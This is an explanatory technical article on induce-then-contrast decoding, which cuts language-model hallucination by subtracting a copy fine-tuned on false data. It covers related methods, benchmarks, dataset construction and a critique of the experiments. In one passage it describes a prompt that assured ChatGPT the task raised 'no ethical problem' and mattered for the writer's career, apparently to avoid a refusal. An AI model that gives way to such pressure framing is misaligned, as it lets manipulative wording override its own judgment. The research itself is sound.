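# Induce-then-contrast decoding: reducing hallucination by subtracting a model fine-tuned to hallucinate

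## What the method does and where it came from

Induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD) is a technique for reducing the number of false statements that a large language model writes. It uses a copy of the model with extra training on fluent falsehoods. As the original model writes, ICD lowers the scores of words that the hallucinating copy favours. The original model's weights do not change.

*Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, introduced induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD) in December 2023. The four researchers, from Soochow University and Tencent AI Lab, published a revised version in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. Most of their experiments use Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. On one test of truthfulness, ICD raised the score of Llama2-7B-Chat, the seven-billion-parameter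 version tuned for conversation, from 37.62 to 46.32.

### How a language model picks the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, if a model has just written "The capital of Australia is" and its only three candidates are "Canberra" with a logit of 2, "Sydney" with 1 and "Melbourne" with 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

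Papers on decoding mostly use the logarithms of these probabilities, here −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Logarithms are convenient because a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Subtracting one log-probability from another is equivalent to dividing the probabilities, and ICD relies on this operation.

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would write "Canberra". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it would write "Sydney" about one time in four, even though the model ranks the right answer first. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that greedy decoding can miss a good sentence that begins with a less probable word, but is still widely used.

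### Hallucination and fine-tuning

Hallucination usually means fluent output that is wrong. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied, as when a summary reports a fall in revenue but the article reported a rise. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts, such as naming Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. ICD is designed to reduce factuality hallucinations.

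Nobody fully understands why models hallucinate. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) suggest in *DoLa* that the training objective may be partly responsible, because a model that learns to predict the next word of a large corpus assigns some probability to statements that merely resemble the corpus. Zhang and colleagues adopt that explanation but see no case for replacing an objective that has otherwise worked well, so they change the decoding step instead.

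Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Standard fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources and leaves a second full-sized model to store. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a less demanding method that freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a pair of rank-8 matrices for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Zhang and colleagues use LoRA to make their hallucinating models.

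### The method in outline

Zhang and colleagues illustrate ICD with the question of how many times Derrick Rose has won the NBA's most valuable player award. The candidate answers are "One", "Two" and "Three". Rose won it once, in 2011. If the original model gives "Two" a slightly higher probability than "One", greedy decoding produces a false answer.

The inducing step is done once, in advance. Someone fine-tunes a copy of the model on false data until it fabricates readily while still writing normal prose. Given the same question, this copy might put far more probability on "Two" than the original does, and less on "One". The contrasting step is done at every token. Both models receive the same text so far, and the program subtracts the copy's log-probabilities from the original's, with an adjustable weight between them. The original ranks "Two" first, but the copy gives it so much more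 probability that the subtraction puts "One" first instead.

The procedure adds no facts to the original model. If that model gave "One" almost no probability, the subtraction would do little to promote it. The subtraction can also give a nonsensical token a high score because the copy assigns it even less probability than the original does. ICD therefore discards tokens that have too little probability under the original model.

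The method assumes that the copy's fabrications resemble the original model's mistakes. If the original wrongly gave "Two" as the number of Rose's awards and the copy invented "Seven", subtracting the copy's predictions would not correct the error.

### From anti-experts to a hallucinating copy

The technique of subtracting a badly behaved model's logits predates ICD. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used it to try to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from continuing harmless prompts with toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 online comments that annotators had marked as toxic, and another, the expert, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. At each token, they subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, doubled the difference and added it to the original GPT-2's logits. They then generated 25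 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, compared with 12.8% when its logits were adjusted.

One of their variants closely resembles ICD, except that it targets toxicity rather than hallucination. It replaces the expert with GPT-2, so the score becomes three times GPT-2's logits minus twice the anti-expert's. Toxicity still fell sharply, to 19.1% of prompts, but the writing got worse. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 25.45 to 52.02, compared with 32.41 when both the expert and anti-expert were used, and the continuations became less varied. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. Their expert and anti-expert had both been trained on online comments, so that style largely cancelled out and the contrast mainly captured toxicity. ICD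 has no matching expert for its hallucinating model, so it also subtracts anything else that fine-tuning changes in the copy.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, skipped the training. They subtracted the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert" model of the same family, for instance a model with 125 million parameters from one with 13 billion. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so a token is suspect if the small model gives it a relatively high probability. In one example, the large model favours repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. After the subtraction, "1961" is strongly favoured.

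Li and colleagues aimed for coherent prose, and factual accuracy was an occasional by-product. They also found that the choice of amateur matters. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, made the text worse because such a crude model makes different mistakes from a large one. They concluded that the amateur should exaggerate the expert's failings. ICD applies this advice to one failing, hallucination, and returns to fine-tuning to create an amateur that exaggerates it.

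Zhang and colleagues credit contrastive decoding as their motivation and describe DExperts as an application of it, but DExperts came out a year earlier. Li and colleagues, who proposed contrastive decoding, call DExperts the closest work to their own. In the 2023 version of the ICD paper, Zhang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that weak models can help draw out the abilities of strong ones as an inspiration, but they omit this from the published version. The link was loose because OpenAI's strong models learned from the weak ones, while ICD subtracts its weak model's predictions.

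Zhang and colleagues consider DoLa the method most similar to induce-then-contrast decoding. DoLa needs no second model. It subtracts the predictions of an early layer of the network from those of the last layer, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers.

Another related method is also abbreviated ICD. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*. It is for models that answer questions about images, and it requires no fine-tuning. The same model runs once with the normal instruction and once with a prefix such as "You are a confused object detector", and the program subtracts the scores from the prefixed run from the normal ones. The table of contrastive methods in *Beyond Tokens* uses "ICD" for this method. Scores for "ICD" on the image benchmarks POPE and MME also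 belong to Instruction Contrastive Decoding, not to the technique of Zhang and colleagues.

### What TruthfulQA and FActScore measure

Zhang and colleagues measure factuality on two benchmarks. One is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and a model trained on a lot of human writing may well answer that you get seven years of bad luck.

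Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. In the multiple-choice version the model writes nothing. A program computes the probability the model gives to each reference answer as a continuation of the question, one answer at a time, and papers derive three scores from these numbers:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best true answer scores higher than every false answer.
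- MC2 is the probability of all the true answers divided by the probability of all the answers, true and false, averaged over the questions.
- MC3 is the share of a question's true answers that score higher than every false answer, again averaged over the questions.

For example, a question might have two true answers, with probabilities 0.004 (the best answer) and 0.002, and two false ones, with probabilities 0.003 and 0.001. The best answer is more probable than both false ones, so MC1 is 1. The true answers' probabilities add up to 0.006 out of a total of 0.010, so MC2 is 0.6. Only one of the two true answers is more probable than every false one, so MC3 is 0.5.

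Zhang and colleagues describe two of these scores imprecisely. They say MC2 tests whether the true answers have more probability than the false ones, which would give this question 1 instead of 0.6. They say MC3 tests whether each true answer scores higher than all the false ones, which would give it 0. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) repeats this wording and explicitly treats the scores as proportions of questions. Lin and colleagues originally defined MC2 as a share of probability, and *LoFiT* (2024) states this correctly. Zhang and colleagues follow the evaluation in DoLa, where MC2 and MC3 are averages over all the answers, so their figures are presumably the standard ones despite the inaccurate description. Chuang and colleagues add that MC1 fluctuates more than the other two because it is a "winner takes all" score.

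TruthfulQA's creators now recommend a version with one true and one false option per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that many people show a model all the options at once, which lets it look for the odd one out. The ICD experiments score each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options.

FActScore tests text that a model actually writes. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, ask a model for a person's biography, split the result into short statements with one piece of information each, and check every statement against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports:

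f(biography) = supported statements ÷ all statements

The model's FActScore is the average, over the biographies it writes, of the fraction of statements that are supported. If it writes one with 8 of 10 statements supported and another with 20 of 40, its FActScore is the average of 80% and 50%, or 65%. If it declines to write a third, the score stays at 65%.

FActScore measures precision, not coverage. Min and colleagues warn that a model can score higher by declining to answer more often or by writing less. Scores also depend on how well known the people are. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best known to 16% for the least known.

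### Why not train on true text?

Zhang and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning the original model on true statements works, although it would be simpler and leave only one model to run. Adding a substantial amount of new knowledge this way takes more data and computing than most researchers have. They also cite an argument from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that fine-tuning can backfire because training a model on answers outside its knowledge teaches it to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge.

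They tried it with 3,500 accurate biographies from Wikipedia. The results appear below beside those for Llama2-7B-Base, the version without Meta's conversational training.

| Model | Prompts answered | Statements per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on true biographies | 99.5% | 29.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama2-7B-Base | 100.0% | 28.6 | 23.6 |

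Training on true data cut the score by more than half. Zhang and colleagues use the first column to explain the drop. The chat model had declined to write about most people, but each of the 3,500 training examples showed it a full answer, so it learned to answer every question, even about people it knew little about.

That probably explains part of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the fine-tuned model had stayed as accurate as before on the 37.5% of people it already wrote about, its biographies of everybody else would have to score about 7.5 for the average to drop to 28.7. That is less than half of what ChatGPT scored on the rarest people. Llama2-7B is a weaker model than ChatGPT, so this is not impossible, but it seems likelier that accuracy fell on familiar people too.

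The fine-tuned model scores close to the base model on all three measures in the table, so training on the biographies may instead have mainly undone Meta's conversational training, including the caution it taught. Zhang and colleagues note that the fine-tuned model lost the chat model's helpful style and gave much shorter answers.

There is also some doubt about which model the control was fine-tuned from. Zhang and colleagues list it as Llama2-7B-Chat plus fine-tuning, but they give training settings only for the hallucinating models, which start from Llama2-7B-Base. If the control also started from the base model, fine-tuning on true biographies raised the score from 23.6 to 28.7, and the experiment doesn't show whether such fine-tuning damages the chat model.

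Even at face value, the control tests only one way of training the model. Zhang and colleagues did not try training only on biographies of people the model could already describe correctly, or adding examples of declining to answer. Either would have tested their explanation directly. They concede that more sophisticated training might succeed, and mention direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

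## Making the false training data

To make Llama2-7B hallucinate, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on falsehoods written in ordinary prose, using a different set for each benchmark. For TruthfulQA, they took 10,000 question-answer pairs from HaluEval, an existing collection of false answers. For FActScore, they had ChatGPT falsify 3,500 Wikipedia biographies. They have released both of the resulting models.

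Each training sample has a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user input such as a question, and a target output (the text the model learns to produce). The falsehood goes in the target output.

### What to change and what to keep

Zhang and colleagues give the example of "ACL 2024 will be held in Bangkok", a true sentence about a computational linguistics conference. ChatGPT might replace "Bangkok" with "Singapore", which makes the sentence false but keeps its grammar, topic and form.

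The unchanged parts matter because ICD subtracts every difference between the two models. Ideally, both models give "will be held in" the same probability, so the subtraction has no effect there, and they differ only on the city. Suppose the original model gives "Singapore" a probability of 0.45 and "Bangkok" 0.40, while the hallucinating model gives them 0.70 and 0.10. With equal weights on the two models, "Singapore" scores ln 0.45 − ln 0.70 = −0.44. The true answer, "Bangkok", scores higher, at ln 0.40 − ln 0.10 = 1.39.

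In one HaluEval example, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60". The false answer, "U.S. Highway 70", is a good false sample because only the number differs. "Well, I think people round there mostly take the old Highway 70" would be a bad one because it is also longer, chattier and less certain. A copy of the model trained on thousands of such answers would learn to ramble, and subtracting its predictions would then favour curt answers whether or not they were true.

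A false sample can also be too absurd to be useful. The original model would almost never write "U.S. Highway Banana", so subtracting a copy trained to write it gains little.

### How HaluEval's false answers came about

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can recognise hallucinations. (These are not the Li and colleagues who proposed contrastive decoding.) The dataset has 30,000 false samples that ChatGPT generated: 10,000 answers to questions, 10,000 replies in dialogues and 10,000 summaries of news articles. It also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, of which human labellers marked 977 as containing hallucinations. ICD uses only the false samples.

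The question-answer pairs came out of a three-step process:

1. Li and colleagues drew questions from HotpotQA, an older question-answering dataset. Each came with its right answer and a short passage of background knowledge.
2. They had ChatGPT write two false answers to each question. For one, ChatGPT received all the instructions at once. For the other, it received them piece by piece in a conversation.
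3. They showed ChatGPT both false answers and had it choose the better one, which went into the collection.

The instructions in the second step ask for an answer that sounds plausible but is false. They give four ways to write one, each with examples: contradicting the background passage, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, or drawing a conclusion that the passage does not support. The false answer can be at most about five words longer than the right one.

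In the third step, the prompt tells ChatGPT to pick the correct answer, and its worked examples pair a correct answer with a false one. In the real cases, both answers are meant to be false, so ChatGPT should pick the one that looks closer to the truth. The resulting falsehoods are fairly convincing. When Li and colleagues later showed ChatGPT a single answer, true or false, and asked whether it was hallucinated, ChatGPT was right 62.59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they added relevant facts from Wikipedia, it was right 76.83% of the time.

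No step checks that the chosen answer is false. If one of ChatGPT's two attempts is correct, the selection prompt makes that attempt more likely to be chosen. The selection step only chooses between two candidates for each question, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as filtering out low-quality samples. Li and colleagues warn that the quality of the samples is limited by ChatGPT's ability to follow complicated instructions, and that the samples still need quality control.

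Another problem is that some of the "hallucinated" answers may be true. Of the 10,000 question-answer samples, 5,102 are in the category of answers that are too general or too specific, which need not be false. For example, "a city in England" is an unhelpful but true answer to the question of which city hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics. The prompt asks for incorrect answers in every category, so many of the 5,102 may well be wrong, but Li and colleagues do not report how many. A copy of the model trained on the true ones would learn to be vague, and ICD would then penalise vagueness.

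Zhang and colleagues mention no screening of their own. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, were more selective when they used the same questions for a related method, which trains on true sentences with a changed loss. They had GPT-4o expand the short answers into full sentences and removed short outputs and low-quality samples, leaving 9,196 entries.

### Rewriting biographies

For the biographies, Zhang and colleagues wrote their own prompt. They told the chatbot that it was an experienced producer of hallucinations and gave it a person's name and a correct biography. They then told it to write a new biography of the same person that changed every atomic fact, such as dates, occupations, relationships and places. They added, presumably to discourage a refusal, that the result would help to build a more factual model, so there was no ethical problem, and that the task mattered greatly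 for the prompt writer's career.

Zhang and colleagues say in their text that ChatGPT wrote the false biographies, but in the caption above the prompt they say GPT-4 did.

Unlike HaluEval's prompt, this one doesn't ask for plausible errors, and no second step selects them. That could weaken the contrast, because models often make small mistakes. Llama2-7B-Chat, for example, wrote that the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov was born in 1904, when the right year is 1900. A false biography with a nearby birth year resembles that mistake more closely than one that changes his nationality and profession. Changing every fact also produces more errors than the chat model makes in its own biographies, where most statements are correct.

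### Does the format matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of format by training one hallucinating model on each of HaluEval's three kinds of sample and subtracting each one separately from Llama2-7B-Chat. *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Sheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to other benchmarks, including the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers the true continuation of a text, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ). The last two columns give the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference.

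| False data | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR Wiki | TriviaQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 37.62 | 54.60 | 28.12 | 56.96 | 46.50 | 23.49 |
| Summaries | 45.22 | 63.67 | 36.33 | 56.56 | 50.76 | 26.23 |
| Dialogue | 46.20 | 64.81 | 37.20 | 57.66 | 50.88 | 26.15 |
| Question-answer pairs | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 | 56.02 | 50.46 | 25.59 |

The format of the false data hardly affects MC1 scores. Question-answer pairs beat dialogue by a single question and summaries by about nine, and each TruthfulQA question counts for 0.12 points. Their lead is clearer on MC2 and MC3, at four to five points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ICD generalises across formats but works best when the false data has the same format as the test.

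The other benchmarks don't support the second half of that conclusion, that the formats should match. TriviaQA and Natural Questions also consist of questions and answers, but the question-answer data did slightly worse on them than the other two formats. On FACTOR, the model scored slightly lower with the question-answer data than with greedy decoding. These gaps are all small.

For 2,614 of HaluEval's 10,000 false summaries, ChatGPT was instructed to write something factual that the article does not directly support. These are faithfulness hallucinations, and some are true statements about the world. Training on HaluEval's summaries still raised MC1 by 7.6 points. Either learning to invent things in summaries carries over to general knowledge, or part of the gain has little to do with the falsehoods in the data.

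### How much data, and whose mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues tried 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 synthetic samples and found that ICD worked better with more. They suggest that even larger sets might help.

They also tested whether the model's real mistakes make better training data than errors invented by ChatGPT. Real mistakes are appealing because ICD assumes that the copy's errors resemble the original model's. They wrote 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia documents, had Llama2-7B-Chat answer them, and paid people to judge the answers. The judges marked 294 as hallucinated, and these became the training set.

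The table below compares these results with one from Zhang and colleagues, who subtracted Llama2-7B-Base without training it on false data, and one from Sheng and colleagues, who pooled all 30,000 of HaluEval's generated samples.

| Training data for the subtracted model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false data (Llama2-7B-Base as released) | 41.79 | 60.44 | 34.38 |
| 294 real errors | 39.22 | 59.27 | 33.11 |
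| 1,000 synthetic samples | 39.12 | 57.61 | 30.68 |
| 10,000 synthetic question-answer pairs | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |
| 30,000 synthetic samples of all three kinds | 41.73 | 67.74 | 41.34 |

Training the copy on the 294 real errors worked about as well on MC1 as training it on 1,000 synthetic ones, and somewhat better on MC2 and MC3. Zhang and colleagues infer that real errors may be more effective per sample. That is plausible, but the real errors may have worked better because they were in the chat model's own style, so the copy's style matched the original model's. HaluEval's answers are often just a name or a number.

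Both small sets did worse than using no false data. The hallucinating models start from Llama2-7B-Base, and subtracting this model already helps because it lacks Meta's conversational training. Fine-tuning on a small set of false answers seems to have removed some of that benefit without adding much. Compared with subtracting the base model unchanged, fine-tuning it on all 10,000 pairs adds 4.5 points of MC1, about half of ICD's total gain of 8.7.

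The amount of training also changed with the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues' main settings are five passes over the data in batches of 256. If they kept those settings throughout, 10,000 samples gave the model about 200 weight updates, 1,000 samples gave it about 20, and the 294 real errors gave it at most ten. More passes might have improved the results from the small sets.

### When more data made things worse

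Sheng and colleagues found that pooling the three kinds of sample lowered MC1 from 46.32 to 41.73, below the score for any one kind alone. This is some evidence against the idea that more data is better. Mixing in less suitable formats can't easily explain the drop, since summaries and dialogue both do well by themselves.

Sheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. They argue that with a lot of data, ICD's hallucinating model learns the particular patterns of its training set and becomes a worse guide to other errors. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that a copy trained on a few types of error tends to reproduce only those types. But the pooled set is more varied than any of its parts, so narrow data alone can't explain the drop. Too much training might, since at the same batch size and number of passes, 30,000 samples mean nearly 600 updates, three times as many as 10,000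 do.

The drop may also be smaller than it looks, because it is large only on MC1, the most erratic of the three scores. MC2 fell by 1.3 points and MC3 rose slightly.

It is also unclear whether the two MC1 figures come from comparable experiments. Sheng and colleagues write that they reran all but one method, ITI, but their nine TruthfulQA scores for ICD with a single kind of data all match Zhang and colleagues' to the second decimal. Separate training runs on different hardware would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so Sheng and colleagues probably took those scores from the earlier paper. If so, the 46.32 and the 41.73 come from different laboratories, and differences in their set-ups may explain some of the gap.

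Sheng and colleagues add to the confusion when they compare model sizes. According to the caption, the hallucinating model was trained on 30,000 samples, but the table lists an MC1 of 46.32 for ICD, the score they report elsewhere for training on 10,000 question-answer pairs.

These results support using 10,000 samples rather than 1,000. The only test with more than 10,000 samples was the pooled one, which changed the mix of formats and probably the number of updates as well as the amount of data. A fair test would need 20,000 or 30,000 samples of one format and a fixed number of updates.

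### Checking for overlap with the test

If HaluEval contained TruthfulQA's questions, the copy could learn the benchmark's false answers, and the subtraction would then make those answers less likely. Zhang and colleagues checked the two datasets for exact matches and shared ten-word sequences. They found neither and concluded that no test data had leaked into the training set.

This rules out wholesale copying, but the check can miss overlap in short texts, because an answer like "U.S. Highway 70" or a question of nine words or fewer can't contain a ten-word sequence. It can also miss paraphrases. For example, a training pair that asked how long bad luck lasts after someone breaks a mirror, with "seven years" as the answer, would pass the check while teaching a misconception that TruthfulQA tests.

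Nothing in particular suggests that many such pairs exist. HaluEval's questions are often about films, schools and companies, while TruthfulQA's are about popular misconceptions. Searching for pairs with similar meanings would check this better than searching for shared wording.

Zhang and colleagues report no corresponding check for the biographies, although the 3,500 training biographies and the 500 people in their FActScore test both come from Wikipedia. Comparing the two lists of names would be enough to find any overlap.

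### Surface cues in HaluEval

An overlap check also can't detect stylistic patterns that HaluEval's false answers share. The hallucinating model is trained only on false answers, so it learns whatever they have in common, including features unrelated to truth.

Length is the clearest such feature. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors, found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, including in HaluEval. The study suggests that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. HaluEval's prompt may be a simpler cause of the pattern there. It allows a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which is often very short, so a false answer can have six words when the right one has only one. Among HaluEval's question-answer pairs, a simple length cutoff separates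 most of the false answers from the true ones.

Wording may be another cue, though the evidence for it is weaker. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested a detector that only measures how many distinctive words an answer shares with the reference answer. They report an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

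Hussain and Kantarcioglu take the 0.98 as a sign that detectors can succeed on HaluEval without recognising hallucinations. But their measure needs the reference answer, and false answers naturally differ from it in wording. The right answer to one HaluEval question is "Conservative". "Labour Party" shares no words with it, but nothing in the phrase itself marks it as false. ICD's hallucinating model isn't trained on the right answers, so it couldn't learn this comparison. It could, however, learn to write longer answers, and ICD would then penalise length as well as falsehood. Whether that raises the score on TruthfulQA depends on how the benchmark's true and false answers differ in length and style.

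## Fine-tuning the hallucinating model

Apart from its data, the hallucinating model gets ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues adjust the weights to make the false outputs as probable as possible. In symbols, they look for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises this sum over the training samples:

−Σ log p(oᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the starting weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and oᵢ are the system prompt, user input and false output of sample i.

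Each token contributes to this sum separately. For example, if the model gives "Singapore" a probability of 0.45 in the false sentence "ACL 2024 will be held in Singapore", that token adds −ln 0.45 = 0.80 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.70 cuts this to 0.36. Most of the other words already have high probabilities, so they add little to the sum and training barely changes their contributions.

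The true answer doesn't appear in the formula, so "Bangkok" becomes less probable only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The formula also has no term that keeps the copy close to the original in other respects, such as tone and length.

### Two recipes

Zhang and colleagues used different settings for their two benchmarks. An epoch is one pass through the data, the batch size is the number of samples used for each weight update, and the learning rate controls the size of the update. The last row is derived from the other rows.

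| Setting | TruthfulQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| False samples | 10,000 | 3,500 |
| Epochs | 5 | 15 |
| Batch size | 256 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Weight updates (approximate) | 200 | 1,640 |

The biography recipe makes about eight times as many updates as the TruthfulQA recipe, but each is far smaller. Both use the Adam optimiser, which usually keeps each change to a weight no larger than about the learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. This limit is 0.1 for TruthfulQA and 0.016 for the biographies, about a sixth as much. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference or compare other learning rates.

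In both cases they train LoRA matrices only for the query, key and value projections, which are weight matrices in the attention part of each layer. The model compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to calculate how much each one matters, then mixes their values in those proportions. The feed-forward parts of the layers, which hold most of the weights, stay fixed.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the rank of their LoRA matrices, which anyone repeating the work would need. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use rank 8 on the same three projections for a related method in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*. One set of rank-8 matrices for all 32 layers of Llama2-7B has about 6.3 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model. Yang, Xiao and colleagues train for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, a tenth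 of the rate in the TruthfulQA recipe.

### Starting from the base model or the chat model

In the ICD paper's formulas, the original model has weights θ and the hallucinating model has weights θ + Δθ, so the hallucinating model is a modified copy of the original. In the experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-Base and subtracted the result from Llama2-7B-Chat. The model cards for the two versions they released, *Untruthful-Llama2-7B* and *Untruthful-Llama2-7B-Bio*, also list plain Llama2-7B as the starting point.

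The two models therefore differ both in Meta's conversational training and in the false data. When they have equal weight, as in the TruthfulQA experiments, a token's score splits exactly into two parts:

log p(chat) − log p(hallucinating) = [log p(chat) − log p(base)] + [log p(base) − log p(hallucinating)]

The first bracket is the effect of Meta's training, and the second is the effect of the false data. Suppose the chat model assigns a probability of 0.30 to both a true answer and a false one. The base model gives them 0.20 and 0.40, and the hallucinating model gives them 0.10 and 0.60. Subtracting the base model's log probabilities puts the true answer ahead by 0.69. Fine-tuning on false data adds another 1.10, for a total lead of 1.79.

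The earlier scores for the untouched base model split ICD's benchmark gains in the same way.

| Source of the gain over greedy decoding | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting Llama2-7B-Base as released | 4.17 | 5.84 | 6.26 |
| Fine-tuning it on 10,000 false answers first | 4.53 | 8.64 | 6.87 |
| Total | 8.70 | 14.48 | 13.13 |
| Share that needs no false data | 48% | 40% | 48% |

(Zhang and colleagues give the MC2 gain as 14.18 in their text, but the scores in their tables differ by 14.48.)

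Subtracting the base version of Llama 2 from the chat version gives 40% to 48% of the improvement without any further training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this part to Meta's training, which treated honesty as an important goal. The chat model by itself does score higher than the base model on MC1 (37.62 against 28.68). But subtracting the base model exaggerates everything Meta's training taught, including politeness and caution, which may also affect the scores.

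The split would be cleaner if Zhang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the chat model on the false data and subtracted its predictions. Yang and colleagues made roughly this comparison, using a system that subtracts a hallucinating model's predictions and adds those of a model fine-tuned on true answers. MC1 was 50.74 with a hallucinating model built from Llama 2's base version, 48.36 with one built from the chat version, and 39.53 with no hallucinating model.

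By these figures, the chat-built version kept 79% of the hallucinating model's benefit on TruthfulQA, 83% on a test of general instructions, 53% on a test of spotting false replies in dialogues, and 12% on news summaries. Yang and colleagues call this version "ineffective", which seems fair only for the news summaries. They attribute the gap to the chat model's honesty training carrying over into the copy, which leaves less to subtract.

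The false data seems to matter more in Yang and colleagues' system than in the original experiments. This could be because they trained on 40,000 false samples instead of 10,000, or because on TruthfulQA they gave the hallucinating model twice the weight of the original.

Subtracting an untouched chat model from itself with equal weights gives every token a score of zero, so any effect of subtracting a fine-tuned copy must come from the fine-tuning, though not necessarily from the falsehoods in the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that further training of a safety-trained model may also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of things it learned earlier. A chat model fine-tuned on thousands of terse answers may lose some of its conversational training and become more like the base model. Subtracting it would then have some of the same effect as subtracting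 the base model.

A hallucinating model built from a chat model can still work very well. In *Lower Layers Matter*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) applied the TruthfulQA recipe to two instruction-tuned models. ICD raised the MC1 score of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 43.13 to 61.76, more than twice the gain on Llama 2, and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 55.26 to 62.62. They didn't try the base versions, so it is unclear whether starting from those would have worked better.

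For Llama 2, Chen and colleagues started from the base model, as Zhang and colleagues had, but got an MC1 of 45.09 rather than 46.32. The 2.4-point advantage that Yang and colleagues reported for the base version is only about twice the difference between these two nearly identical experiments, so it is weak evidence for preferring base weights.

### A smaller hallucinating model

The hallucinating model can be smaller than the original. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ShearedLLaMA, an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama2-7B, to hallucinate and subtracted it from Llama2-7B-Chat.

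| Hallucinating model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 37.62 | 54.60 | 28.12 |
| 1.3B, fine-tuned | 43.01 | 65.57 | 38.20 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |

The small model gives 62% of the larger one's gain on MC1 and about 76% on the other two scores. It also beats the 7B base model without fine-tuning on all three, so training a small model on some false data helped more than using a model closer in size without that training.

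Zhang and colleagues didn't subtract the 1.3B model, ShearedLLaMA, without fine-tuning it first, so it's unknown how much of the improvement comes from the false data. The difference in size probably doesn't explain the MC1 gain. When they subtracted the 7B chat model from larger chat models, MC1 fell from about 37.7 to 28.15 for the 13B model and 33.66 for the 70B model. But ShearedLLaMA lacks Meta's conversational training, and that alone may have helped, as it did with the 7B base model.

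### Checking the model before use

The hallucinating model has to write fluently but get facts wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested for both by reversing the contrast to favour the hallucinating model's predictions over the original's. If the two models differ mainly in factual accuracy, the resulting text should be fluent but false.

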